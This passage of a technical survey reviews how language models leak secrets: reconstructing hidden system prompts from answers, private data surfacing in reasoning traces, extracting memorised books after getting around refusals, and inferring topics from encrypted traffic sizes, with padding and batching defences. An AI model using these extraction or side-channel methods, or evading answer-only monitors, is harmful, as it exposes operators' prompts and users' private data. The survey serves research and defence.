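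Zhang and colleagues reconstructed system prompts using only four queries. Each query requested sixteen short items in reply to an ordinary question about the service, which again made 64 pieces of text. The reconstructions preserved the meaning much better than the wording. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's store for customised chatbots, they scored 90 out of 100 for similarity of meaning but only 6 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences.

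The length of the hidden prompt had little effect on how well the program captured its general meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested synthetic system prompts that averaged between 108 and 433 tokens. The reconstructions averaged between 173 and 204, so the program expanded the short prompts and condensed the long ones. Similarity stayed between 97 and 98, while BLEU fell from 37 for prompts of about 200 tokens to 14 for the longest.

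Inversion can't reveal an instruction that has no effect on the answers an attacker sees. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user enters a certain keyword, and then to become a futurist. Without the keyword, an attacker would recover only the historian's instructions, however many answers they collected.

Later methods needed fewer answers. Li and Klabjan used five and did not train a model. GPT-3.5 proposed five candidate prompts, generated an answer from each, compared these answers with the real ones and revised the candidates over five rounds. On system prompts, their reconstructions scored on average 5.8 percent higher for similarity in meaning to the originals than those from Zhang and colleagues' method. But such scores depend heavily on the embedding model used to measure similarity. On one test set, their reconstructions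 scored 90 with one model and 71 with another.

Ye and colleagues recovered only two of 500 synthetic system prompts exactly, using eight answers of up to 256 tokens and access to the target model's weights. But when GPT-4o was used to judge similarity, it scored their reconstructions 94 out of 100, compared with 79 for the method of Zhang and colleagues on the same prompts.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, reduced the number of answers to one. They trained a model to write backwards, predicting each token from those that follow it, so that it could start from an answer and work back to the prompt. It reached a BLEU score of 63 with the small model Qwen3-0.6B, but only 17 when the answers came from Llama-2. They also report an "exact" score of 65 for Qwen. This can't be the share of prompts recovered whole, because a perfect copy would also count fully towards their score for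 overlapping tokens, which is slightly lower.

| Method | Text available to the attacker | Hidden prompts | Shared wording (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 answers of up to 64 tokens | User prompts | 56.8 | 96.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 64 short items from 4 queries | Synthetic system prompts | 36.8 | 98.1 |
| Ye and colleagues | 8 answers of up to 256 tokens | Synthetic system prompts | 24.3 | 92.8 |
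| Li and Klabjan | 5 answers | Mixed, mostly user prompts | – | 90.1 |
| Suhail and colleagues | 1 answer | User prompts of 25 to 30 tokens | 63.1 | 86.1 |

The experiments used different models, prompts and embeddings, so the scores are only roughly comparable. The drop from 64 answers to one is also partly due to an easier task, since a prompt of 25 to 30 tokens is only about one sentence long. None of these experiments recovered the wording of a system prompt of several thousand tokens from a single ordinary answer.

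### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose a common way to measure such attacks. T is the secret, and Z is everything the attacker observes in one response. Z may be the answer alone, or the answer with its token probabilities or the model's reasoning trace. The mutual information I(Z; T) is the average number of bits that a query leaks.

Suppose a system prompt is one of K equally likely texts. Identifying it takes log₂ K bits. If no answer adds more than I bits to what the attacker already knows, N answers provide at most N × I bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result about guessing from incomplete information, then gives a minimum for the probability of a wrong guess:

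P(error) ≥ 1 − (N × I + 1) / log₂ K

An attacker who wants this probability to be at most ε therefore needs

N ≥ [(1 − ε) log₂ K − 1] / I

queries. If the prompt contains 1,000 bits of information that the attacker doesn't know, and the attacker accepts a 10 percent risk of error, this comes to 899 / I. At 10 bits per answer, the minimum is 90 answers. At 5 bits it is 180.

The result is a minimum, and a real attack may need more queries. For a four-digit PIN and yes-or-no answers, the formula gives 11 queries, but even the best questions would take 14, because 13 answers can distinguish only 8,192 of the 10,000 possible PINs, too few for a 90 percent chance of success.

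Kaneko and Baldwin also give a simpler bound, which they apply to secrets of every kind:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

The simpler bound can't be right in general. If a prompt is equally likely to contain a certain rule or not, and an answer reveals which without error, that answer leaks one bit and a single query is enough. Yet for an error rate of 1 percent, the simpler bound gives log₂(100) / 1 = 6.6, or at least seven queries, and this minimum grows without limit as ε approaches zero. The Fano bound avoids this mistake. With K = 2 its value is below zero, which is unhelpful here but consistent with the correct answer.

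The error is near the end of the proof. Kaneko and Baldwin argue that the uncertainty remaining after the attack is less than log₂(1/ε), and conclude that the attacker must have gained at least log₂(1/ε) bits. Even if the first claim is true, it implies only that the attacker gained more than H(T) − log₂(1/ε) bits, where H(T) is the entropy of the secret. For the PIN, the simpler bound is wrong in the other direction, giving four queries when 14 are necessary.

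The formula is more useful as a rule of thumb for weak, noisy evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each new answer then shifts the odds a little, and the number of answers needed grows with log(1/ε). This describes only one kind of attack, so an operator should not treat the result as a safe number of queries to allow.

The experiments covered attacks that extract system prompts, obtain harmful answers, and recover text a model was trained to forget. For system prompts, Kaneko and Baldwin used five models from the OLMo 2 and Llama 4 families and drew random samples of 1,000 prompts. They allowed up to 2,000 queries per attack. Some attackers adapted their queries to earlier responses, while others only rephrased the same request.

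Pooling the three kinds of attack, Kaneko and Baldwin report that success took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen with the reasoning trace. A trace gives the attacker more text to read, and it can also contain personal data, as the next section describes. But token probabilities add no words to the answer and still cut the number of queries about tenfold, so the length of the visible answer is a poor guide to how much a query leaks.

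For adaptive attacks, the number of queries needed was about inversely proportional to the estimated leakage. Kaneko and Baldwin take this as confirmation of their simpler bound, but the Fano bound also divides by I and predicts the same relationship, so the experiments can't distinguish between the two. Attackers who only rephrased their request needed far more queries and did not follow this pattern. Lowering the temperature reduced the leakage and made all three kinds of attack slower.

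These results should be applied to system prompts with caution, for two reasons. First, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated how much a response revealed about whether the attack had succeeded, not about the text of the prompt. Success is a yes-or-no label, and information about it can't exceed one bit, so their estimates can't stand in for I when the secret is a long text. Second, they counted an extraction as successful if it scored at least 80 percent on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. This score can be misleading. Li and colleagues took an instruction to read a user's calendar and summarise its events, changed it into an instruction to refuse to do so, and found that the reversed version scored 84.

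### When the number of queries is unlimited

A cap on answer length lowers I, the most that one answer can leak, and so raises the minimum number of queries. If the leak per token stays the same, halving the cap doubles the number of answers an attacker needs and leaves the total amount of text unchanged. The cap therefore slows extraction, but it doesn't limit how much of the prompt leaks to an attacker who can send any number of queries.

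Zhang and colleagues' user-prompt test already worked with answers of at most 64 tokens. In their system-prompt test, a cap of one short item per answer would have raised the number of queries from four to 64, which is still small for a chatbot user. A very strict cap could have a greater effect, because an answer of one or two words may be the same under many prompts. But as long as the answer sometimes depends on the prompt, it leaks something, and the attacker can ask again about another part.

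The extra queries give the operator more to observe. Nayan and colleagues built AdvGuard, a detector that examines a user's whole session. It first checks each query for an obvious extraction attempt. It then links the query to the most similar earlier one, and a neural network classifies the resulting pattern as an attack or a normal conversation in which someone rephrases a question. In tests with two automated attacks that adapted to its responses, exact leaks fell to 0–1 percent and leaks of partial text to 1–9 percent. AdvGuard wrongly flagged at most 3.4 percent of harmless traffic.

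AdvGuard does not cover attackers who split their queries among several accounts, because it analyzes each session separately. It also checks only queries, not answers, so it would probably find little evidence of an attack if the attacker asked just four ordinary questions about what a service can do.

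## Private data in long answers and reasoning traces

Many models need private data to do their work. An assistant that makes appointments may have its user's age, address and medical history in its context, and a hospital's chatbot may have several patients' records. Writing more gives a model more chances to repeat such data, but also more room to work out what it should leave out of the answer. When Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) forced models to reason for longer in *Leaky Thoughts*, private data appeared more often in the reasoning trace and less often in the final answer.

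### Forcing models to reason for longer

Green and colleagues wrote prompts that each contained the profile of an invented person, a task such as booking a restaurant table, and a request for one item from the profile. Giving the person's age would be appropriate for a doctor's appointment but not for a restaurant booking. They used three models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, whose reasoning traces averaged about 350 tokens when their length was not controlled. They then fixed the length at values between 175 and 1,050 tokens. If a model produced the end marker too early, their software replaced it with a phrase such as "But, wait".

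Increasing the reasoning from 175 to 1,050 tokens raised the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure by 9.85 percentage points on average, but it also raised the share of reasoning traces that used at least one private item by 12.35 points. Two of the three models also became less likely to share data that the task required, with appropriate disclosures falling by 7.8 and 3.5 points.

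Length alone may not explain the change in the answers, because a phrase like "But, wait" also prompts the model to reconsider. Green and colleagues suggest that this is why the models shared less. The same amount of added text without such phrases might not have changed the answers.

The share of traces containing private data increased much less than trace length did. In the main test, without forcing, that share was about 54 percent for these models. If private items appeared at a constant rate per token, tripling the length would raise it to about 90 percent. The measured increase was only 12 percentage points, even though the longest traces were six times as long as the shortest. The models probably mention the data early, so a shorter trace would often still contain them.

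The kind of leak supports this reading. Green and colleagues examined 100 traces containing private data and classified about three quarters of the leaks as plain restatements of a single item, such as "The user's age is 34". Although the prompts included an instruction to write placeholders instead of real data, seven of the eight reasoning models in the main test did so in about 1 percent of traces or fewer. The eighth, DeepSeek-R1, did so in about 5 percent.

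Operators often hide the trace from users, but it can still leak. Green and colleagues found that an average of 5.55 percent of answers contained some of the reasoning, because the model kept reasoning after it had begun to answer. For one model, s1, the figure was 26.4 percent. They also planted an instruction that made the models repeat their reasoning. In 24.7 percent of cases, this revealed at least one private item that a similar attack on the system prompt did not.

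However, the most common cause of leaks in the answers was misjudging what the situation called for, which accounted for 39.8 percent in a sample of 100. Repeated reasoning accounted for only 9.4 percent, so cleaning the trace solves only part of the problem. When Green and colleagues replaced all private data in the traces with placeholders before the models answered, the answers' privacy score rose by about 3 points, but the models shared about 8 points less of the data they should have shared.

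### Leaks that appear only in the trace

Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, measured how often a reasoning trace contains protected data that the answer omits. The system prompt contained the records of three invented people, including the logged-in user, and an instruction not to give anyone another person's data. Otroshi Shahreza sent 630 requests for protected data in six languages and searched both the answers and the traces for identifiers such as social security numbers, birth dates and diagnoses.

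| Model, with reasoning on | Leak in the answer | Leak only in the trace | Leak in either place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 79% | 7% | 87% |
| Apertus 70B | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42% | 22% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 27% | 50% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 75% | 13% | 89% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 0% | 49% | 50% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 3% | 3% |

The percentages are rounded and cover only replies in which the model finished its reasoning. A monitor that reads only answers would find almost no leaks from Olmo 3.1 32B Think, yet half of its replies contained protected data in the answer or the reasoning trace. Turning reasoning on reduced leaks in Qwen3 8B's answers from 55 to 42 percent, but leaks in the traces brought the total to 65 percent. For Apertus 8B, an open Swiss model, reasoning also increased leaks in the answers, from 69 to 79 percent. Telling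 the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning did not significantly reduce trace-only leaks for any of them.

Some traces contained records unrelated to the question. When a user asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think reproduced other people's data in 32 percent of its replies.

Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with passwords in *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*. Their models were supposed to reveal a piece of information only to users who gave the right password. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never revealed the password or the information in its answers to other users, but Google's summaries of its reasoning often contained the password. The researchers limited reasoning models to 400 tokens of output, which was evidently enough for these leaks.

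In *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025), Qiao, Liu and colleagues examined secrets that no single document states. In one example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report for a manager. The assistant finds a restaurant charge, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact entry for a competitor's recruiter and a search about non-compete clauses. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report.

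Qiao and colleagues built 1,000 such cases, each of which a model could complete without stating the sensitive conclusion. They ran four models with reasoning on, producing 4,000 pairs of traces and answers. The conclusion appeared in both the trace and the answer in 2,855 pairs, only in the trace in 440 (11 percent), only in the answer in 402, and in neither in 303. The 11 percent figure is low partly because most answers leaked the conclusion. Of the 743 answers that did not leak it, 59 percent came with a trace that stated it.

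### More text, more inference or more of the task

A model that writes more might disclose more private data because there is more text for the data to appear in. It might also infer more from scattered facts, or share private data while doing more of the task. These explanations call for different defences, since a length budget limits the amount of text directly but affects inference and task progress only indirectly.

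In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models converse while one carried out a task for its user, such as negotiating with a landlord. They measured completeness, the share of necessary personal details the model passed on, and leakage, the share of inappropriate details it passed on. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest averages, with 26 percent completeness and 0.9 percent leakage. Qwen3 4B Thinking had the highest, with 41 percent and 4.0 percent. The other five models were in between, and those with higher completeness generally leaked more.

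This correlation doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because a model with high completeness may also write more, infer more or take less care. Comparing the same models under different instructions is more informative. When Sharma and colleagues told the models to complete the task at all costs, average completeness rose by 5.7 points and leakage by 0.9 points. This supports the explanation that doing more of the task causes leaks, although the models may also have written more. When the instructions asked for care with personal data, Qwen3 4B Thinking's leakage fell by two points, while average completeness across the models stayed at about 33 percent.

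The effect of the careful instructions suggests that the link between capability and leakage can be weakened, although Sharma and colleagues call it "a structural feature of current agentic systems". An experiment by Qiao and colleagues also suggests this. After they trained Qwen3-32B on examples of safe and unsafe answers, leakage in new test cases fell from 78.4 to 64.8 percent, while task completion fell only from 98.8 to 97.4 percent.

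Sharma and colleagues also compared conversations of one and six turns. Qwen3 4B Thinking's leakage tripled, from about 1.6 percent with one turn to 4.9 percent with six. Leakage hardly changed for Qwen3 8B Thinking, according to their table of results, and stayed below 1 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In the six-turn conversations, most models leaked the most in the first or second turn and less in each later one. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, because each additional turn also brings a new message from the other model and another chance to advance the task.

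The evidence for inference is stronger. Qiao and colleagues varied how many tool results a model had to combine, both to complete the task and to reach the sensitive conclusion. As this number rose from two to five, leakage rose from 78.7 to 93.4 percent, while task completion stayed between 97 and 99 percent. Better task completion can't explain much of that rise, but longer text could, since a model probably writes more when it has five results to report than when it has two.

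Otroshi Shahreza asked for short answers, either a number or a yes or no, to questions such as whether another person in the records had a mental-health diagnosis. Each question was paired with two versions of the record that had different correct answers, so a model that ignored the record could get both right only by chance. Apertus 8B got both right in 26 percent of pairs without reasoning and 91 percent with it. Qwen3 8B improved from 19 to 75 percent. The requested answers were equally short in both conditions, so the models disclosed more because they used the record better, not because they wrote longer answers. The test does not show how much reasoning the models needed, because Otroshi Shahreza switched it on or off without varying its length.

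Even a refusal could reveal information about a person's diagnosis. With reasoning on, Qwen3 32B refused to answer the mental-health question for 75 percent of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25 percent of those without one. If both groups were equally common, knowing whether the model refused would reveal about 0.19 bits on average. When it didn't refuse, the model mostly gave a plain "no" for people without such a diagnosis, which revealed more.

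None of these experiments changes length alone, so the effect of the additional text itself remains unknown. A cleaner test would keep the facts and the task the same and add reasoning that neither prompts the model to reconsider nor helps it make the inference.

### Memorised text

Models can also leak private or protected text that is not in their context, because they memorise parts of their training data. Researchers call this extraction when a model reproduces the text exactly or almost exactly. A short answer is enough to leak a memorised telephone number, but the amount leaked from a memorised book grows with the length of the continuation.

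The standard test gives a model 50 tokens of a known text and checks whether its next 50 tokens match the original exactly. It misses copies with small errors. In one example from *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the model's measured probability of producing the exact continuation was zero, but its probability of producing a version within five edits was 86 percent.

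Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They started with a sentence or two from the beginning of a book and asked the model to continue, again and again. Only passages of at least 100 words that closely matched the original, in the right order, counted as extracted. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

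| Model | Share of the book extracted | Requests to continue | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | 821 words |

Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so Ahmed and colleagues had to get around their safeguards. GPT-4.1 reproduced about 3,200 words before refusing again at the end of the first chapter.

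The table shows the best runs for a famous book, but the settings differed between models, so it is not a ranking. Ahmed and colleagues tried thirteen books, and most of their experiments recovered 10 percent or less. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94 percent of four books, two of them still under copyright in the United States. Even the 1.3 percent of *A Game of Thrones* that came from Grok 3 amounted to about 3,700 words. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and no model could continue it.

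Short answers did not prevent extraction. Ahmed and colleagues limited Claude to 250 tokens per reply because longer replies sometimes led to refusals. Each of the 480 replies still added an average of about 160 words of the book. An operator who imposed the same limit would have slowed the extraction, but would also have made the model less likely to refuse.

### When every token has a privacy cost

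Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a program's output depends very little on any one person's data. It is also the clearest case in which output length itself exposes private data. A hospital might want a model to write invented patient notes that resemble its real ones without revealing who was in the originals. The guarantee requires that the probability of every possible text stay nearly the same if the hospital removes any one real note.

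Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, use a version that measures the difference with the Rényi divergence. If P(x) is the probability of a text x with the note and Q(x) its probability without it, the divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = [1 / (α − 1)] × ln Σₓ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α)

The guarantee holds with a privacy loss of ρ if, for every note and every α greater than 1,

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ρα

and the same is true with P and Q exchanged. A smaller ρ means stronger privacy. As α approaches 1, the Rényi divergence becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which the square root law also uses. It follows that the text reveals on average at most ρ / ln 2, or 1.44ρ, bits about any one note to someone who already knows all the others.

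The loss adds up because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a loss of at most ρ whatever came before it, each step multiplies the sum in the formula by at most e^((α−1)αρ). After T tokens, the factor is at most e^((α−1)αTρ). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α−1 gives a divergence of at most Tρα, so the total loss is at most Tρ. A privacy budget is the largest total loss the operator will accept, and generation has to stop when the budget runs out.

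To limit the loss per token, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, let many documents contribute to each choice. As Vinod and colleagues describe the method, the model computes its scores for the next token separately for each of B documents. The software cuts off all scores below −C or above C, averages them and draws a token at temperature τ. Replacing one document with an empty text can change an average score by at most s = 2C/B. Rearranging the formula that Vinod and colleagues give for the draw yields the loss per token:

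ρ = s² / (2τ²)

With C = 10, which they report as the recommended value, 100 documents and a temperature of 1, s is 0.2 and each token adds 0.02 to the privacy loss. A text of 50 tokens has a total loss of 1 and can reveal at most 1.44 bits about any one document. At 500 tokens, the loss is 10 and the limit is 14.4 bits, slightly more than the 13.3 bits of a four-digit PIN, so the guarantee no longer rules out the leak of a whole PIN. The actual leak may be much smaller than these limits.

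Generating ten 50-token texts from the same documents causes as much privacy loss as generating one 500-token text, so limiting the length of each response is not enough. The operator could generate 500 tokens with the privacy loss of 50 by using about 316 documents instead of 100, because the loss per token is inversely proportional to the square of the number of documents. This more than triples the computation, since the model has to process every document for every token. Raising the temperature to 3.2 would have the same effect on privacy, but the text would probably be incoherent.

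Vinod and colleagues reduce the privacy loss by clipping only the difference between the model's scores with and without a document. The model's general knowledge of the language then adds nothing to the loss, and the clipping threshold C can be about 1 instead of 8. With the same number of documents, this lowers the privacy loss per token by a factor of about 64. Amin and colleagues reduce the total loss by not counting tokens that the model could have predicted without the sensitive data. The total then depends more on the number of remaining tokens than on the length of the whole output.

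The savings depend on the text being recreated. *SynBench* (2025) describes an attempt to recreate a collection of patients' comments about psychiatric drugs with a method that also uses public predictions where it can. About 90 percent of the tokens still had to come from the private data, and the privacy budget ran out before the method had produced enough text to represent the whole collection.

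This kind of protection does little for a chatbot that must answer from a single record. With one document instead of 100, the same formula gives a loss of 200 per token, or a limit of 288 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most 16.6 bits, so the limit would not restrict what it could reveal. An ordinary chatbot has no such limit per token, and even a one-word answer such as "yes" can disclose a diagnosis.

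## What the length of a response reveals by itself

The leaks in the previous sections reach someone who can read the model's output. Chatbots encrypt their answers before sending them, so an eavesdropper on the user's Wi-Fi network or at the internet provider can't read them, but can still see the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data. Researchers have used these to identify the topics of conversations and sometimes to reconstruct whole sentences.

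### From packets to lengths

Most chatbots stream their answers, which means that the server sends each token as soon as the model has produced it. The user can start reading at once, but each token or small group of tokens then travels in its own packet. As *Whisper Leak* explains, the standard encryption for web traffic adds a constant number of bytes, C, to each message:

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

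If each of a service's messages has 100 bytes of overhead, packets of 102, 106 and 101 bytes contain tokens of two, six and one characters. Some services instead resend the whole answer so far in every message. For these services, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, found the token lengths by subtracting the size of each message from the size of the next.

Sending the complete answer at once hides the individual tokens, but an observer can still estimate their number from the response time, because a model generates tokens one after another at a fairly steady pace. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, found correlations of at least 0.987 between token count and generation time for models on their own machine. For GPT-4o, which they reached over the internet, the correlation was only 0.37. They suspected that varying server load and methods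 for speeding up the model weakened the correlation, and they could partly correct for this by measuring the service's current speed.

### Total length

The number of tokens in a translation depends on the language. Tower, a translation model derived from Llama 2, needs about twice as many tokens for Korean as for its other languages. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie recorded the typical pattern for each of Tower's ten languages, then tried to guess which language a user was translating English sentences into. With 50 translations from the same user, they were right 82.5 percent of the time on average. With one translation, they were right 48 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for blind guessing.

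The researchers got this result by combining the token count with the number of bytes in the original and in the translation, both of which an eavesdropper can see. Bytes per token alone gave about 70 percent. Chinese, Russian and Korean were easy to recognise, but the Romance languages were easy to confuse with one another. The average barely changed when the researchers estimated the token count from response times, with the server in Oregon and the user in Ohio.

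In a second experiment, models sorted texts into two categories and explained each decision. Explanations for one category tended to be longer. Across twelve tasks, the length of the input and the token count of the output predicted Gemma 2 9B's decision correctly 63 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The difference in length grew when the operator's prompt contained sample answers with longer explanations for the same category. With such samples, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie identified GPT-4o's decision correctly 86.9 percent of the time on five of the tasks. When they estimated the token count from timing over the internet, they still reached 74.7 percent.

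If the two categories are equally common, the whole secret is one bit. If the errors also fall evenly between the categories, a guess that is right 66.7 percent of the time provides 0.08 bits, and one that is right 86.9 percent of the time provides 0.44 bits.

The token count can't carry much more than this in any single answer. An answer of at most L tokens can have L different lengths, so its token count carries at most

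log₂ L

bits. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, that is 12 bits. Cutting the cap to 512 tokens makes the longest answer eight times shorter, but still leaves 9 bits. At 64 tokens, too few for many useful answers, 6 bits remain. An observer who counts characters instead of tokens can learn slightly more, since 4,096 tokens of English come to about 16,000 characters, or 14 bits.

A sender who chooses the length deliberately has the same 12-bit limit. One answer of up to 4,096 tokens therefore can't encode every possible four-digit PIN, which takes 13.3 bits. Two answers of up to 100 tokens each can, because their lengths have 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible combinations, one for each PIN.

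To reach the ceiling, the sender would have to use every length equally often, and a monitor would soon notice an assistant that answered simple questions with thousands of tokens. The capacity is lower if the sender keeps to the usual distribution of lengths or if the observer measures length imprecisely. If the observer can distinguish only lengths that are 50 tokens apart, a cap of 4,096 tokens leaves about 82 usable lengths, or 6.4 bits. Lowering the cap to 512 leaves about ten lengths, or 3.4 bits, which is again a reduction of only three bits.

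### The length of each token

A list of token lengths contains far more information than the token count alone, but turning it back into text is difficult. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says a woman has two things, a four-letter noun followed by a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so about 800,000 sentences fit the same lengths.

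Most sentences that fit a given sequence of token lengths are implausible, and chatbots often use stock phrases. Weiss and colleagues trained a language model on hundreds of thousands of GPT-4 answers to convert token lengths into text. The model reconstructed each answer in segments of roughly one sentence, using its guess for one segment as context for the next.

They tested it on 10,000 other GPT-4 answers and scored how close each reconstruction was in meaning to the original, with 1 as the maximum. They counted a score above 0.5 as a success because most people in a survey of 100 thought that reconstructions above this level gave away the original's content or topic. The paper's best-known figures are for first segments, of which 53 percent were successes and 27 percent scored above 0.9. For whole answers, the shares were 38 and 9 percent, and only 1.4 percent had a perfect score.

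A reconstruction that counted as a success could also get the sensitive detail wrong. In one example, which scored 0.66, the original was about the effect of alcohol on the liver, but the reconstruction replaced "liver function" with "sleep patterns". An eavesdropper would have learned that the user asked about alcohol and health, but would have been wrong about what worried them.

On captured traffic, the success rate for first segments was 30 to 53 percent for ChatGPT, customised GPTs and Microsoft's Copilot. It was 18 percent for OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models, because the API sent tokens in pairs. Success also fell, from 53 to 28 percent, on topics outside the training collection.

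The capacity of this signal grows with the answer. If tokens had between 1 and 16 characters, each length could carry up to log₂ 16 = 4 bits. But the lengths follow from the text, so they can't contain more information than the text itself:

H(lengths) ≤ H(answer)

Llama2-7B-Chat, for instance, had roughly 2.5 bits of freedom per token in its wording, which sets the upper limit for its token lengths.

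| Cap on the answer | Most bits in the token count | Most bits in the token lengths, at 2.5 per token |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 12 | 10,240 |
| 512 tokens | 9 | 1,280 |
| 64 tokens | 6 | 160 |

A cap on length therefore reduces this signal in proportion. But it may not protect the topic, because a shorter answer would still include the first sentence, which was the easiest to reconstruct and often reveals the topic.

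### The pattern of the whole stream

An eavesdropper can identify a conversation's topic without reconstructing any text. For *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or chose one sensitive topic, whether money laundering is legal, and wrote 100 versions of the question. They sent these repeatedly to 28 commercial models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and the times between packets, and tested them on versions of the question that had not appeared in training.

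Each classifier's score measured how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms, with 100 percent being perfect. For 13 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored 98 percent or more. The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models. Packet sizes were usually much more informative than timing.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how well an eavesdropper would do if only about one conversation in 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that the eavesdropper could find a fifth of these conversations without any false alarms. They rightly advise caution about this projection. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary question in 10,000 would have a 31 percent chance of making no mistakes on 11,716 questions, yet in the projected traffic it would raise five false alarms for every conversation it correctly identified. A government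 able to investigate everyone flagged might still find it useful.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez et al., 2026) compared how well the total amount of data and the pattern in which it arrived identify the model that wrote an answer. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten open models on their own server. Identifying one of ten models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits, and they estimated that the sizes of bursts (runs of consecutive packets in the same direction) revealed 3.02 of them. A classifier that used burst sizes was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for one that used the total amount of data.

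The result was similar for six kinds of request, including programming, mathematics and summaries. A classifier identified the kind of request from the pattern of the response in 67 percent of cases, compared with 37 percent from the total amount of data and 17 percent by guessing. Removing the total from the classifier's inputs hardly changed its accuracy, so hiding only the total length would have given almost no protection here.

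In *NETECHO*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to recover both the user's question and the model's answer. Their program searched a collection of known conversations for those with similar traffic, then had language models write a question and answer that fitted the observed pattern and refined the result over three rounds. They counted an attempt as successful if the average similarity to the originals was at least 50 percent, and report success in about 95 percent of cases on medical and legal questions.

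This threshold was too easy to meet. The conversations the program retrieved as a starting point already averaged 69 percent similarity for the medical questions and 52 percent for the legal ones, probably in part because the questions followed common templates. The improvement from that starting point is better evidence. For legal answers, similarity measured letter by letter rose from 42 percent to 49 percent with GPT-4o's API, and to 94 percent in the most exposed set-up. The traffic therefore allowed a close reconstruction only for some services, and for others it added little to what the topic already suggested.

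### Padding and batching

Padding adds meaningless data to a message to disguise its size. Batching sends several tokens together so that an observer sees only their combined length. If five tokens have between 1 and 16 characters each, their separate lengths can carry up to 20 bits. Their sum has only 76 possible values, so it can carry at most about 6.2 bits. The drawback of batching is that the answer appears in bursts.

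Providers adopted these defences in two waves. After Weiss and colleagues reported their attack in February 2024, most of the affected companies changed their systems within a month, and the network company Cloudflare began adding random padding. Four companies, including Anthropic and Perplexity, did not respond to repeated messages over six weeks. McDonald and Bar Or notified providers of their attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. The scores for the 28 models predate these fixes.

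OpenAI's API now adds random characters to streamed messages by default, according to the documentation page *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*. Developers who trust their network can turn this off to save bandwidth.

Later tests still found leaks. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests of GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers, random padding lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. The two researchers, who work at Microsoft, judged the reduction probably enough to remove the practical risk from current attacks.

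Random padding hides the length of a single token quite well, but it hides the total length of a long response poorly because the padding averages out. Suppose a server adds between 0 and 15 characters to each token. Over 500 tokens, an observer can subtract the average padding and estimate the total length with an error of typically about 100 characters, or 5 percent of an answer of some 2,000. Padding also leaves the number and timing of the packets unchanged.

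Sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models that McDonald and Bar Or tested, but GPT-4o mini's score fell only from 98.2 to 94.8 percent. Gemini 1.5 Flash already sent about 55 tokens at a time, but its score was still 83.5 percent. Adding fake packets at random moments lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 98.1 to 93.3 percent and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

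Zhang, Wu and colleagues tested how much topic information would remain if padding hid all the sizes. The observer could then see only how many tokens arrived together. The table gives the share of conversations in which their classifier picked the right topic from ten options.

| Service | Medical, sizes visible | Medical, sizes hidden | Legal, sizes visible | Legal, sizes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
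| DeepSeek's chatbot | 98.2% | 73.3% | 92.9% | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek's API | 93.7% | 72.6% | 88.7% | 53.8% |
| A chatbot built on GPT-4o | 92.0% | 11.2% | 89.2% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o's API | 73.0% | 11.0% | 80.7% | 10.1% |

Padding would reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance for GPT-4o, but not for DeepSeek. To save time, DeepSeek's model predicts several tokens at once and keeps those that pass a check. Predictable passages therefore arrive in larger groups, so the pattern of packet arrivals carries information about the text even if every packet has the same size. GPT-4o's API sent two tokens per packet 98 percent of the time, so its grouping carried no information about the text.

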